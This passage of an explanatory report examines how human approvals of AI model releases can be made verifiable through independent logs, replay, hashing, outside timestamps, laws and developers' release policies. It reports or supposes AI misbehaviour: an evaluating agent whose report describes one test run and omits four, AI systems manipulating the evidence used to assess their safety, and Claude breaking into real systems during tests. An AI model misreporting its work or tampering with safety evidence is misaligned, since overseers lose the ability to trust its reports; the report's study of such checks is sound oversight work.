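Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest another way to reduce the uncertainty but leave it for future work. The gateway through which an agent acts could run on protected hardware that proves which program is running. The investigator could then check that the company had not switched off the logging. A stolen hardware key or a route around the gateway would still defeat this.

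### Independent records of a human approval

An approval leaves fewer traces than an agent's run, but it usually passes through several systems that could keep their own records. In the release case, these might contain:

| System | Possible record | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider, which signs employees in | The reviewer's account signed in at 14:08 and confirmed a fingerprint at 14:25 | What the reviewer approved, unless the request included the approval's digest |
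| Document server | It delivered the view 0a97 and the report 51d3 to that account at 14:10 | Whether the screen displayed them correctly |
| Model gateway, through which all requests to the AI pass | Every request and reply in the five test runs | Whether any run bypassed the gateway |

The investigator can compare these records with the company's log in both directions, as in *Hearsay*. If the log contains an approval at 14:25 but the identity provider has no sign-in that day, someone may have added the approval later. If the document server delivered a report to a second reviewer whose decision is missing from the log, the company may have removed a refusal. A mismatch may also have an innocent explanation, such as a reviewer who opened the file and then went on holiday, so it is only a reason to ask questions.

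The model gateway is the best source of evidence for the omission that no reviewer could have noticed. If its record contains five test runs and the report describes only one, the investigator knows about the other four without relying on the evaluating agent.

The reviewer can keep an independent record too. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, Fernandez (2026) proposes a record for cases in which an AI agent has stopped and a person must decide whether it may continue. The system assembles the evidence, and the person signs the evidence and the decision together with a key that the system does not have. The system therefore cannot forge the decision, and if the person later changes the evidence, the signature no longer matches. In tests with 200 signed records and nine kinds of attack, the checking program detected every attack. Fernandez leaves stolen keys out of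 scope.

Such a signature does not stop the company from deleting a refusal. The review software could therefore send the reviewer a copy of each signed decision with the log's current head digest. The copy is less than a page long and protects the reviewer if the company later rebuilds the log and blames them for the release.

How much the other systems help depends on who runs them. Sharif's draft recommends that a component independent of the agent write the log, because such a component would have no incentive to omit or alter anything. That is plausible if the agent is the suspect, but not if the suspect is the company that runs the component.

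Many companies already buy some of these services from outside providers. An identity provider or document host with thousands of customers has little reason to falsify one approval, but the company's administrators may be able to delete entries or shorten the retention period. The investigator should ask for the provider's own copy of the log, not an export the company prepared.

AI developers are in a harder position than a bank that uses another company's model. The bank can ask its supplier for the supplier's copies of the requests, but a developer that tests its own model on its own servers is also the supplier, so no outsider has a copy of the five runs. To provide one, the developer would have to let an outside evaluator run the gateway, which gives the evaluator access to dangerous prompts and answers. If the developer refuses, the investigator can still compare the log with records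 that other companies made for their own purposes, such as a cloud provider's bill for the computing time of five runs.

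## Replaying a log to rebuild the evidence and the decision

With the company's log in hand, the investigator can try to rebuild what happened between 14:02 and 15:00. Engineers call this replay, but they use the word for three procedures that prove different things:

| Procedure | What it needs | What a match shows | What a mismatch shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the stored evidence view again | The saved files and their digests | The approval covers these bytes | Someone changed a file or kept the wrong one |
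| Recomputing steps that follow fixed rules | The recorded inputs, the program and its settings | The recorded result follows from the recorded inputs | An input, the result or the program has changed |
| Running the AI model again | The full prompt, the same model and its settings, and every tool result | This model can produce this text | Often nothing, because honest reruns differ too |

### Stored views and fixed steps

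Opening the stored view is simplest because the investigator only has to load view 0a97 and check its files against manifest 7b2e.

Recomputing works for any step whose result depends only on its inputs, such as counting failed tests or checking a policy. Suppose the release policy allows up to three failed tests in the reported run. The investigator feeds in the saved results of run 4, which had three failures, and gets "release permitted", as in the log. The investigator can also change an input, such as the policy. The five runs had 9, 7, 8, 3 and 6 failures, an average of 6.6, so a policy that applied the same limit to the average would have blocked the release.

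*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) applies this to an AI agent trying to deploy software. Separate services sign statements that the tests passed, that two people approved the code and that a scan found no serious vulnerabilities. A fixed policy then permits or denies the deployment, and anyone with the log can later check the signatures and run the policy again. If a service signed a false statement, the policy gives the same wrong decision both times.

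When a step involves an AI model, replay software usually treats the model's reply as a recorded input. *The Log is the Agent* (2026), a design for agent software, stores each reply under a hash of the whole request. During replay, the software looks up the reply instead of calling the model. *AgentRewind* (2026), a system for resuming agents' runs from an earlier point, handles tool results in the same way, so if an agent sent an email, replaying the run doesn't send it again.

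*Faramesh* (2026), which describes a system for authorising agents' actions, excludes the agent's reasoning from replay because it is "probabilistic, opaque, and unstable across time". *PACE* (2026), a defence for agents that use tools, allows new model calls but reports them separately, as a non-deterministic replication.

### Why the same prompt gives different text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. It scores every possible next token, and the software usually picks at random among the likely ones. Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026) that a fixed seed, the starting value of the random number generator, makes these picks repeatable. Setting the model's "temperature" to zero removes the random choice, so the software always takes the highest-scoring token.

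The text can still vary because computers round numbers. If a computer keeps only three digits, the order of addition changes the result:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

A graphics chip usually processes requests from several users in one batch, and the order in which it adds numbers depends on the batch's size and shape. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different token scores on a busy server and a quiet one. Some software libraries cause differences even for a single request. In one such test in *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026), a token's score at the 280th step changed from 24.625 to 24.5, so another token moved ahead and the rest of the text diverged.

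For an agent, a different token can mean a different action. When Qi and colleagues changed the batch layout for 188 requests to use a software tool, the model made a different tool call in two of them.

The agent's surroundings also change. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed cannot keep a web page or a database the same. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that one model's prompt template inserts the current date. When a test ran past midnight, the new date alone made the answers to as many as 37.6% of the problems diverge.

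Companies that use another firm's hosted model have even less control. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that vendors' updates can change results under the same model name. *A Large Language Model-Based Framework for Automated Game Quest Testing* (2026) reports that none of the five hosted models it used offered a seed or a deterministic snapshot. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), some of the newest models may not accept a temperature setting. Once a vendor retires a model, customers cannot rerun it. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, gives the typical example of an engineer who cannot replay yesterday's successful run after a failure today.

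### How reproducible models are in late 2026

Engineers who control the servers can remove much of this variation, partly by keeping more digits in each calculation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared 32,640 token choices made alone with the same choices made in a batch of 32. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 320 changed. With a more precise 16-bit format, 45 changed, and with 32 bits none did, but 32-bit arithmetic needs about twice the memory and computing time.

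Three recent projects tried other remedies:

| What changed between runs | Texts that differed before | Texts that differed after |
|---|---|---|
| Other requests in the batch (Qi and colleagues) | 47% of pairs of runs | None |
| Type of graphics chip (Cooper and colleagues) | 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and test | 0% to 0.08% |
| Batch size, 1 or 32 (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty) | 53.8% of texts | 38.1% |

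Qi and colleagues give the protected request the same position and dimensions in every batch. This made responses about 5% to 7% slower in vLLM, a popular program for running models. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab produced 1,000 identical outputs with a different method, but its first version cut the server's throughput by about 61.5%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). Qi and colleagues' method slows the server less because it works only for one type of chip, one set of software versions and one batch size.

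Cooper and colleagues instead make different chips do most of their additions in the same order. With their fix, only one problem in the study still gave different text. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained the model to leave a larger gap between its two best tokens, which helped less and lowered accuracy on maths problems by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

They also found that a model can look reproducible by accident. Batch size made no difference to one model's scores with texts of 512 tokens, but with texts of 384 tokens, about 54% of its steps changed slightly in batches of 8 or 16. A company that tested only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that it could reproduce any report.

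Exact reruns don't always require special software. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, got identical bits from ordinary programs by keeping the conditions the same. The company would have to record five things:

1. The model of graphics chip.
2. The exact model weights, in the number format used.
3. How it split the model across chips.
4. The versions of all the software, including any custom code.
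5. The batch size at every step.

It would also need the seed and the other sampling settings. The method failed for a few compressed models whose software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. The program reproduced a small model's calculations bit for bit, so an investigator may not need the company's hardware.

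### What a rerun can prove

If the company recorded all these conditions, a rerun is a strict test. If someone changed "3 failed tests" to "1 failed test" after the agent wrote the report, a rerun using the stored tool results would produce the original "3 failed tests".

A statistical comparison is possible when the bits don't match exactly. *DiFR* (2025) compares the recorded tokens with those a trusted copy of the model chooses using the same seed. Within 300 tokens, this method could almost perfectly distinguish the right model from a copy compressed to 4-bit numbers.

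Without such controls, a different report on the second attempt is not evidence of tampering. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, changing the type of chip changed the text for about 85% of problems in a typical configuration.

Even an exact match doesn't show when the model ran, or how many times. The company could have tried twenty seeds, kept the most flattering report and logged only its seed, and the rerun would still match bit for bit.

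### What the company has to store

The company therefore can't count on regenerating the report when someone asks for it. It has to store at least the following:

| Record | Why nobody can reliably regenerate it |
|---|---|
| Every model reply, including rejected ones | A rerun may differ, or the model may no longer be available |
| Tool results, web pages and database answers, as the agent received them | The source may have changed |
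| The evidence view, including the picture of any chart | New software may draw it differently |
| The reviewer's questions, reasons and decision | A person can't repeat the decision without knowing what happened next |
| Seeds, salts, clock readings and timestamp tokens | They belong to one moment or one random draw |

The company can recompute counts, policy results and digests if it keeps the inputs, the program and its settings. For example, *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of language models' research ideas, archives every raw reply and calculates all its results from the archive, because hosted models may not give the same reply twice.

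### Two logs that replay correctly

Suppose the company wrote its log on the day of the release. The investigator replays it in four steps:

1. The stored replies and tool results rebuild the five test runs with the recorded numbers of failures.
2. The review software turns the report and results into the view 0a97.
3. The files match the manifest 7b2e in the signed approval.
4. The policy check gives "release permitted".

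Suppose instead that the company released the model without a review and kept no records. Five months later, there is an accident. The company sets a computer's clock back and runs the evaluation repeatedly until a report happens to warn of exactly that failure. It then has the software build a view and a manifest, and a willing reviewer signs an approval dated 14:25 on the release day.

| Check | Log from the release day | Log from five months later |
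|---|---|---|
| Stored replies lead to the recorded results | Yes | Yes |
| The rebuilt view has the recorded digest | Yes, 0a97 | Yes, 8c25 |
| The manifest matches the approval | Yes, 7b2e | Yes, e92c |
| The policy check gives the recorded result | Yes | Yes |
| An outside timestamp covers the manifest | Yes, 14:09:20 on the release day | None, or one from five months later |

The later log passes the first four checks because the company generated all of the log's parts together. Even an exact rerun of the model would match, since the model did write the report. Replay tests whether the parts of a log are consistent, so showing that they existed before the decision requires a timestamp from outside the company.

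An investigator shouldn't treat a perfect replay as a sign that a log is authentic, because a genuine log may replay less smoothly than one built afterwards. If a server failure lost one tool result, the replay of the genuine log stops there, whereas someone building a log afterwards can repeat the work until nothing is missing.

Replay software that works correctly can also reproduce false data. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, altered software reported failed tests as passes, both to the agent and in the record. A replay of that record would return the same false passes.

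### Scoring whether someone could rebuild a decision

An investigator can check whether a log contains enough for a replay before attempting one. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, July 2026) proposes a score for this. Two safety evaluations may both report that a monitor (a program that watches an agent) stopped an attack, even though one saved the full run and the other only the result.

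The design covers eight properties:

- what the agent did
- which permission applied
- what the monitor saw
- which policy was in force
- who or what was responsible, including any human approver
- whether someone could rerun the decision under different conditions
- whether the evidence is enough to judge the claim
- whether the agent showed signs of knowing that it was in a test

Each property has a list of required items, and its score is the share of them that the log contains and links to the decision. Permission, for example, requires the requested action, the verdict, the rule and the authority behind it. If a log contains and links three of these four items, it scores 0.75 for permission. A claim's main score is the lowest score among the properties it depends on, because a detailed list of actions cannot make up for a missing permission.

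The released software is simpler. It checks twelve fields, gives each 1, 0.5 or 0 points, and takes the average. A public recording of a coding agent had three complete fields, five partial ones and four missing ones:

(3 × 1 + 5 × 0.5) / 12 = 0.458

Solozobov reports six scores:

| Log | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public recording of a coding agent | 0.458 | Insufficient |
| Public recording of a web research agent | 0.458 | Insufficient |
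| Log from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, with a stand-in model | 0.667 | Conditional |
| Constructed log with thorough records | 0.833 | Conditional |
| Constructed billing conversation, basic records | 0.542 | Blocked from release |
| The same conversation with added records | 0.667 | Passed the release check |

The two billing logs describe the same successful conversation. The added fields included the exact model version and the identity of the monitor. The two public recordings have equal scores but are missing different fields, so the list of missing fields is more useful than the score.

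None of the six logs met the conditions for rerunning the decision with a change, such as a different permission. The software checks only some of those conditions, but the three logs that were not constructed failed a basic one because they lacked the exact model version.

The evidence for the score is thin. Solozobov chose the required items alone and has not yet tested whether other experts would choose the same ones. Solozobov also ran no replays, and half of the study's logs were constructed. Two of the twelve fields come from the person running the software or from the software itself. Only one of the three full marks for the coding agent's recording came from the recording's contents.

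The score measures whether evidence is present, and Solozobov states that a decision can be fully reconstructable while the claim about it is false. The score also doesn't measure when someone wrote the evidence, so the log written five months after the release could score as high as the genuine one.

### Proof drills

A log with every field filled in is of little use if nobody at the company can find the right files. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* therefore proposes a regular exercise in which a team rebuilds one recent, real case from its records within a set time. The essay suggests starting with a 72-hour limit for some kinds of work and adjusting it to the risk.

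The team has to produce a short case file with four parts. For the release, these would be:

1. A timestamped trail of the test results, the report, any human edits, the approval and the release.
2. The model version, instructions and settings in force that day, with the approval for any important change to them.
3. The main inputs behind the decision and their sources.
4. The person responsible, the checks they made, monitoring results from the period, and the reasons for any later changes.

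The company may redact or restrict access to confidential material, but an independent reviewer must still be able to follow the whole case. The Regulatory Review does not treat a missed deadline as proof of wrongdoing. Someone has to fix the gap, and the team repeats the drill.

The essay reports no results from real drills, so it is unclear how many companies would pass. A dishonest company could also forge a case file in 72 hours. An outside examiner could prevent this by choosing the case and asking for the manifest digest and its timestamp token immediately. The company could then take three days to find the files, but they would have to match the digest it had already handed over. Some drills should also use cases at least six months old, because recent ones won't reveal whether the company deletes its records too early.

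### Storage, privacy and deletion

Text takes up little space. Suppose each of the five runs has 1,000 transcripts of 6,000 tokens, at about four bytes per token:

5 × 1,000 × 6,000 × 4 bytes = 120 megabytes

Copies of web pages and screenshots need more storage, and the model's internal calculations would need the most. For a small model with 36 layers, saving just 2,560 two-byte numbers per layer for each token would take about 5.5 terabytes for the same runs. Cankaya considers it infeasible to store all these values and suggests keeping a hash of one late result, which depends on the calculations before it.

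An exact rerun also requires the model's weights. A model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, but one copy is enough for every evaluation of the same build.

Privacy is harder to manage, because a full recording copies everything the agent read. *Chronicle* (2026), a tool for testing agents by replaying their runs, removes secrets and personal data before it writes a recording. If the reviewer saw the unredacted text, the recording won't match what they approved. The company should therefore redact the evidence before the reviewer opens it. Rerunning a hosted model also raises the privacy problem, because the company has to send the vendor the same data again.

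If the reviewer needs the sensitive details, the company can encrypt each file that contains them with a separate key and list the encrypted version in the manifest. To delete a file, the company destroys every copy of its key, which also makes the copies in old backups unreadable. The manifest still has the digest 7b2e, so the approval and its timestamps remain valid.

Some kinds of replay no longer work after the deletion. If the file was a test transcript, the investigator can still open the rest of the view and recompute the policy check from the saved number of failures. But nobody can recount the failures in that transcript or rerun the model on it.

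A company could also use a privacy rule as an excuse to destroy the four runs that the report left out. It can guard against suspicion of this by setting its deletion dates before the release and getting a timestamp token for the schedule. The investigator can then check whether the company deleted a file on the planned date or chose the date only after the accident.

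## What laws and AI developers' policies require

A deletion schedule also has to respect whatever the law tells the company to keep. Several laws and standards cover parts of a sign-off, though lawmakers wrote most of them for other purposes. Four questions show how much each would help the investigator in the release case:

1. Must the company keep the evidence?
2. Must it tie the approval to that evidence?
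3. Must the recorded time be trustworthy?
4. Can an outsider check all this?

### The EU AI Act and logging standards

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores people for credit. A language model isn't high-risk just because it is powerful, so the release of build r7 would fall under separate rules for general-purpose models. The high-risk rules still matter because they contain the act's provisions on logs and human oversight.

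Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. Zhao et al. point out that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation using it to keep any logs they control for at least six months. If someone contests a loan refusal after eight months, the log may already have been deleted.

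Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The article doesn't require a record that anyone did these things.

Remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, has stricter rules. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The log must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who checked it. Such a log is close to an approval record, but a company could meet the requirement without storing a digest of the image or using an outside clock.

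None of these duties applies yet. Regulation 2026/1744, published in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, credit and biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices (European Union, 2026). Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

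The same regulation gives the EU's AI Office powers over many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. Its officials may copy and seal records, question staff and order a company to keep documents. The office can impose a fine up to five years after an infringement, but the minimum period for keeping logs is six months.

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, could help companies put Article 12 into practice. A draft went to national standards bodies in 2025, and in September 2026 Zhao et al. described guidance on logging as still in preparation. The standard's stated scope covers common logging capabilities and a shared model of what a log contains, but not approvals, digests or timestamps. A common format would make a company's log easier to read, but it would not make it harder for the company to alter the log.

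The IETF's draft on authorising AI agents is stricter, though not binding. Zhao et al. quote its rule that "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident".

### Electronic signatures in the drug industry

On the second question, US drug regulation comes closest to a yes. Since 1997, the rule 21 CFR Part 11 has set conditions under which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts electronic records and signatures in place of paper. If a drug company had an AI system write a study report that FDA rules require, the scientist's electronic sign-off would have to meet these conditions.

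A signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship. So a scientist who signed as a reviewer can't later appear in the file as the person who approved the study. The company must also link the signature to the record so that nobody can move the signature to another record "by ordinary means". A database administrator has other ways to move it, so a link that satisfies the rule may be much weaker than a cryptographic signature over the record's digest.

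Part 11 also requires a secure audit trail that the computer writes and dates automatically. Changes must not hide earlier entries, the company must keep the trail for as long as the record, and FDA inspectors may copy it. But the company may use its own clock to date the entries. In 2003 guidance, the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail requirement and some others, but companies still had to follow the agency's other rules on records.

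### Qualified timestamps in the EU

The EU's eIDAS Regulation sets requirements for trustworthy timestamps, which Part 11 lacks. A qualified timestamp must come from a provider that a national authority supervises, use a clock linked to international standard time, and bind the time to the data so that any change to the data is detectable. Courts in every member state must presume that the time is accurate and the data unchanged.

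If T1 and T2 in the release case were qualified timestamps, anyone who disputed the times of 14:09 and 14:25 would have to show that they were wrong. A court can't reject an ordinary timestamp just because it isn't qualified, but the company may have to prove that the authority that issued it was reliable.

A 2024 amendment added a similar presumption about the order of entries in qualified electronic ledgers. Neither presumption covers what happened before an entry reached the provider. The law doesn't require AI companies to use either service.

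### Evidence rules in US courts

In a US federal court, the company would first have to show that its records are what it claims. Two rules in force since December 2017 let it show this with a written certificate instead of a witness. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by a system that produces accurate results, so an engineer could certify the review software's log. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, which people usually verify by comparing hash values, according to the committee that drafted the rule.

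The comparison under Rule 902(14) can happen long after the decision. Suppose an expert copies the company's folder six months after the release, hashes the original and the copy, and certifies that the digests match. The court can then trust that the copy matches the folder, even if the company created the folder only a week before the expert copied it. The other side can still challenge the records, but it would need evidence of its own.

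Under proposed Rule 707, if a party offered machine output that resembles expert testimony without an expert witness, the court would apply the reliability standard it applies to experts. The output would have to rest on sufficient data and a reliable method, reliably applied to the case. A company that offered the agent's report as proof of safety might then have to explain why the report rests on one run out of five.

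The US judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Under the usual timetable, it could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest, so courts cannot apply it yet.

| Rule | Keep the evidence? | Tie the approval to it? | Trustworthy time? | Outside check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Logs, for at least six months | Only for biometric matches, and without a digest | No outside clock | By authorities |
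| ISO/IEC 24970 | Describes logging, but is voluntary | Not in its stated scope | Not in its stated scope | Easier with a common format |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Yes, for records that FDA rules require | Yes, against ordinary means | The company's own clock | By FDA inspectors |
| Qualified timestamp | No | Only if the company puts T1 in the approval | Yes | By anyone with the file and token |
| Rules 902(13) and 902(14) | No | No | No | By the opposing party |
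| Proposed Rule 707 | No | No | No | By the court, for reliability |

### Who approves a release at three AI developers

AI developers' own policies are more specific about who decides. Anthropic's policy is version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July. The company's policy page, updated on 2 December, still lists that version as current (Anthropic, 2026).

The policy centres on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. A report goes through these steps:

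1. Staff experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues look for gaps and weak methods, and outsiders usually comment too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, receive the report with the feedback and decide whether to approve it.
4. After the approval, they send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors.

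The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk that other developers pose. The public version may have redactions, but at least 200 employees see the full text. Where the policy requires outside review, the reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it.

The order of these steps is the weak point for an investigator. The board, the trust and the outside reviewers could each confirm what the report contained, but they normally receive it only after the approval. Anthropic may later require the outside review to come before the board's. Until then, the company could send the trust the report's digest before the chief executive signs, which would establish which version the chief executive had without disclosing its contents.

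Risk Reports don't accompany every release. For a release between two reports, the policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for approving deployment decisions based on Anthropic's risk assessments, but it doesn't list the documents the officer must have. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. That firm has the same task as the investigator, and the policy doesn't specify which records it will receive.

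Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. The group works from two documents, one on the model's dangerous capabilities and one on its safeguards, and OpenAI records the group's decision and reasons. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees that decision.

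That framework is changing. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI considered the framework a poor fit for its newer systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied it on 1 September, when Astra became the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. When rules change this quickly, the approval record also needs a digest of the policy in force, because an investigator may otherwise judge a September decision by a December policy.

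The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case before the general release of a model that reaches a critical capability level. A safety case is a written argument that the risks are acceptable. A corporate governance body then decides whether the argument is adequate.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership | A corporate governance body |
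| On which documents | Risk Report and feedback | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, with the group's recommendation | Safety case |
| In what order | Draft, feedback, approval, then board and trust | Reports, recommendation, decision, with oversight by the board | Capability test, safety case, decision |
| What it publishes | Redacted Risk Reports and system cards | System cards | Model cards and safety reports for recent Gemini models |

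None of the three policies requires hashed evidence or a timestamp from outside the company.

### AI-generated evidence in risk reports

These approvals increasingly rest on work that AI systems did. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of its own models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an instance of Mythos 5 spent 24 minutes searching internal chats, documents and code for anything the draft had misrepresented or left out.

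Claude called the section largely faithful but made three criticisms. One part was more reassuring than the full record supported. A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also redacted an entire incident that Claude considered among the most informative. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but didn't expand the report to address them.

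Publishing a critical review is unusually open, but readers still need to know whether Claude, the chief executive and the outside reviewers all had the same draft. If each review and the approval included the draft's cryptographic digest, anyone with the internal version could check whether they did.

The same report also describes evidence that Claude produced. For eleven months, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's platforms for human feedback. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging that would have sent the traffic for review. About 50,000 people generated roughly 133 million exchanges without these safeguards.

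Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent. The Next Web gives these numbers:

| Transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From other people's deliberate attempts to find weaknesses | 378 |
| Remaining | 62 |

Staff read all 62, plus 30 transcripts chosen at random from the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The conclusion about the transcripts they didn't read depends on how rarely Sonnet misses something. Anthropic could carry out the review only because the raw transcripts had survived even though the normal logging was off.

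An AI search can also miss a whole group of files. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The company disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had missed.

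Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as serious. Anyone who approved the July findings approved an incomplete list in good faith. A manifest of the transcripts searched in July would have shown which set was missing and protected that person from being accused of ignoring the fourth incident.

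Published documents also change. An Anthropic changelog (2026) lists corrections made on 25 June to the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The summary had given the alignment risk as "low", while the detailed section gave it as "very low". The card had also described a grading change that had not yet been applied in the runs that produced the published scores. The changelog doesn't record which version the person who approved the release had read, or whether that person had relied on the summary.

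By September, "low" was the intended rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next models, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, explains that the company had raised its risk estimate because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. A record containing only "alignment risk: low" would not show that the label was a mistake in June but deliberate in September.

### What outside reviewers could check

METR has reviewed parts of both Risk Reports. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the February report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that most of the relevant tests had become too easy to be informative, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR published both the original and updated reviews, with an appendix on the differences.

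Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the August report. They could judge the report's reasoning, but not whether the transcripts behind it were complete. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and made no redactions. Anthropic has announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and the reviewers expect different terms in future.

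OpenAI has started letting outside assessors work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first. The arrangements include a secure on-site workplace, discussions with employees, a dispute procedure and publication rules. The assessors may be able to examine original files, but if they arrive after a release, they will see what the company has then, which may differ from what it had at the time of the release.

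The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report moderately encouraging, presuming that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst of it. Readers of any developer's report have to presume the same, because they see only what the company chose to include.

### Reports that the law requires before release

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to publish a transparency report before or when they release a model. In it, large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of any outside evaluators. If they redact something, they must keep the full text for five years. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about these risks. It doesn't require developers to publish or preserve every transcript behind a summary.

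New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made large developers record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and keep these records for five years after retiring the model. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

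Companies can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Those that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office a detailed report on each of the riskiest models by its release, or in some cases up to 15 working days later. They must also keep technical documentation for at least ten years.

The AI Office's copy is the closest thing to an anchor in these rules. If the office logs a report at 14:40 and the company releases the model at 15:00, the investigator can prove that the report existed before the release, even without a digest. But the copy doesn't prove that the reviewer had the report at 14:25, and it doesn't cover the raw test results or the approval.

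Regulators' copies matter most for models that stay inside a company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) explains that all three regimes call for reports on the risks of internal use. It recommends a new report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it publicly.

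In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU code, and Anthropic has a similar compliance framework. None of the three regimes requires developers to hash the evidence behind a release or have an outside party timestamp it. Of the texts in this section, only the notes to Rule 902(14) discuss hashes as a normal way to authenticate files, and only the eIDAS Regulation sets standards for outside timestamps. Companies can choose whether to use either method.

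### Whether the law should require hashes and outside timestamps

A short rule could require a large developer to place the signed approval between two outside timestamps, as in the release case, before it releases a model. The manifest would cover the raw test results, the report, the evidence view and the policy in force. A regulator would receive two small tokens and no confidential files.

The best argument for such a rule comes from Anthropic's own policy. Anthropic warns that AI systems used inside AI companies could manipulate the evidence used to assess their safety. It expects that such systems may eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments, and calls for "very high evidentiary standards" when they do. It also plans to keep central logs of all critical development work. If the company's AI agents can write to those logs, a digest held elsewhere would protect both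 the company and the public.

Release decisions also take weeks, and the evidence changes in that time. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic's chief executive might extend the delay if the company's progress on safety was not good enough by January. If Anthropic then releases the model, outsiders can find out what changed only if the company saved an unalterable copy of the November evidence before it had the January results.

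Opponents can reply that the serious problems of 2026 were not forgeries. Nobody needed a digest to see that a survey of 16 people was weak evidence, and a digest would not have turned the filters back on. A company might even present a timestamped report as if the timestamp proved the content was reliable. On this view, regulators should focus on getting outside experts inside the companies.

The objection is right about priorities, but the two measures support each other. An assessor who arrives in March can use a digest made in January to check whether the files they are given are the ones the decision was based on. Making the digests would also take few resources away from other work, because a large developer makes perhaps a few dozen such decisions a year and each would need two tokens.

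Requiring a particular hash function would be a mistake because it may later prove weak, as SHA-1 and the weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 show. The eIDAS Regulation instead requires that nobody can change the data unnoticed and leaves the methods to technical standards. A rule for AI developers could do the same and add a duty to renew old timestamps.

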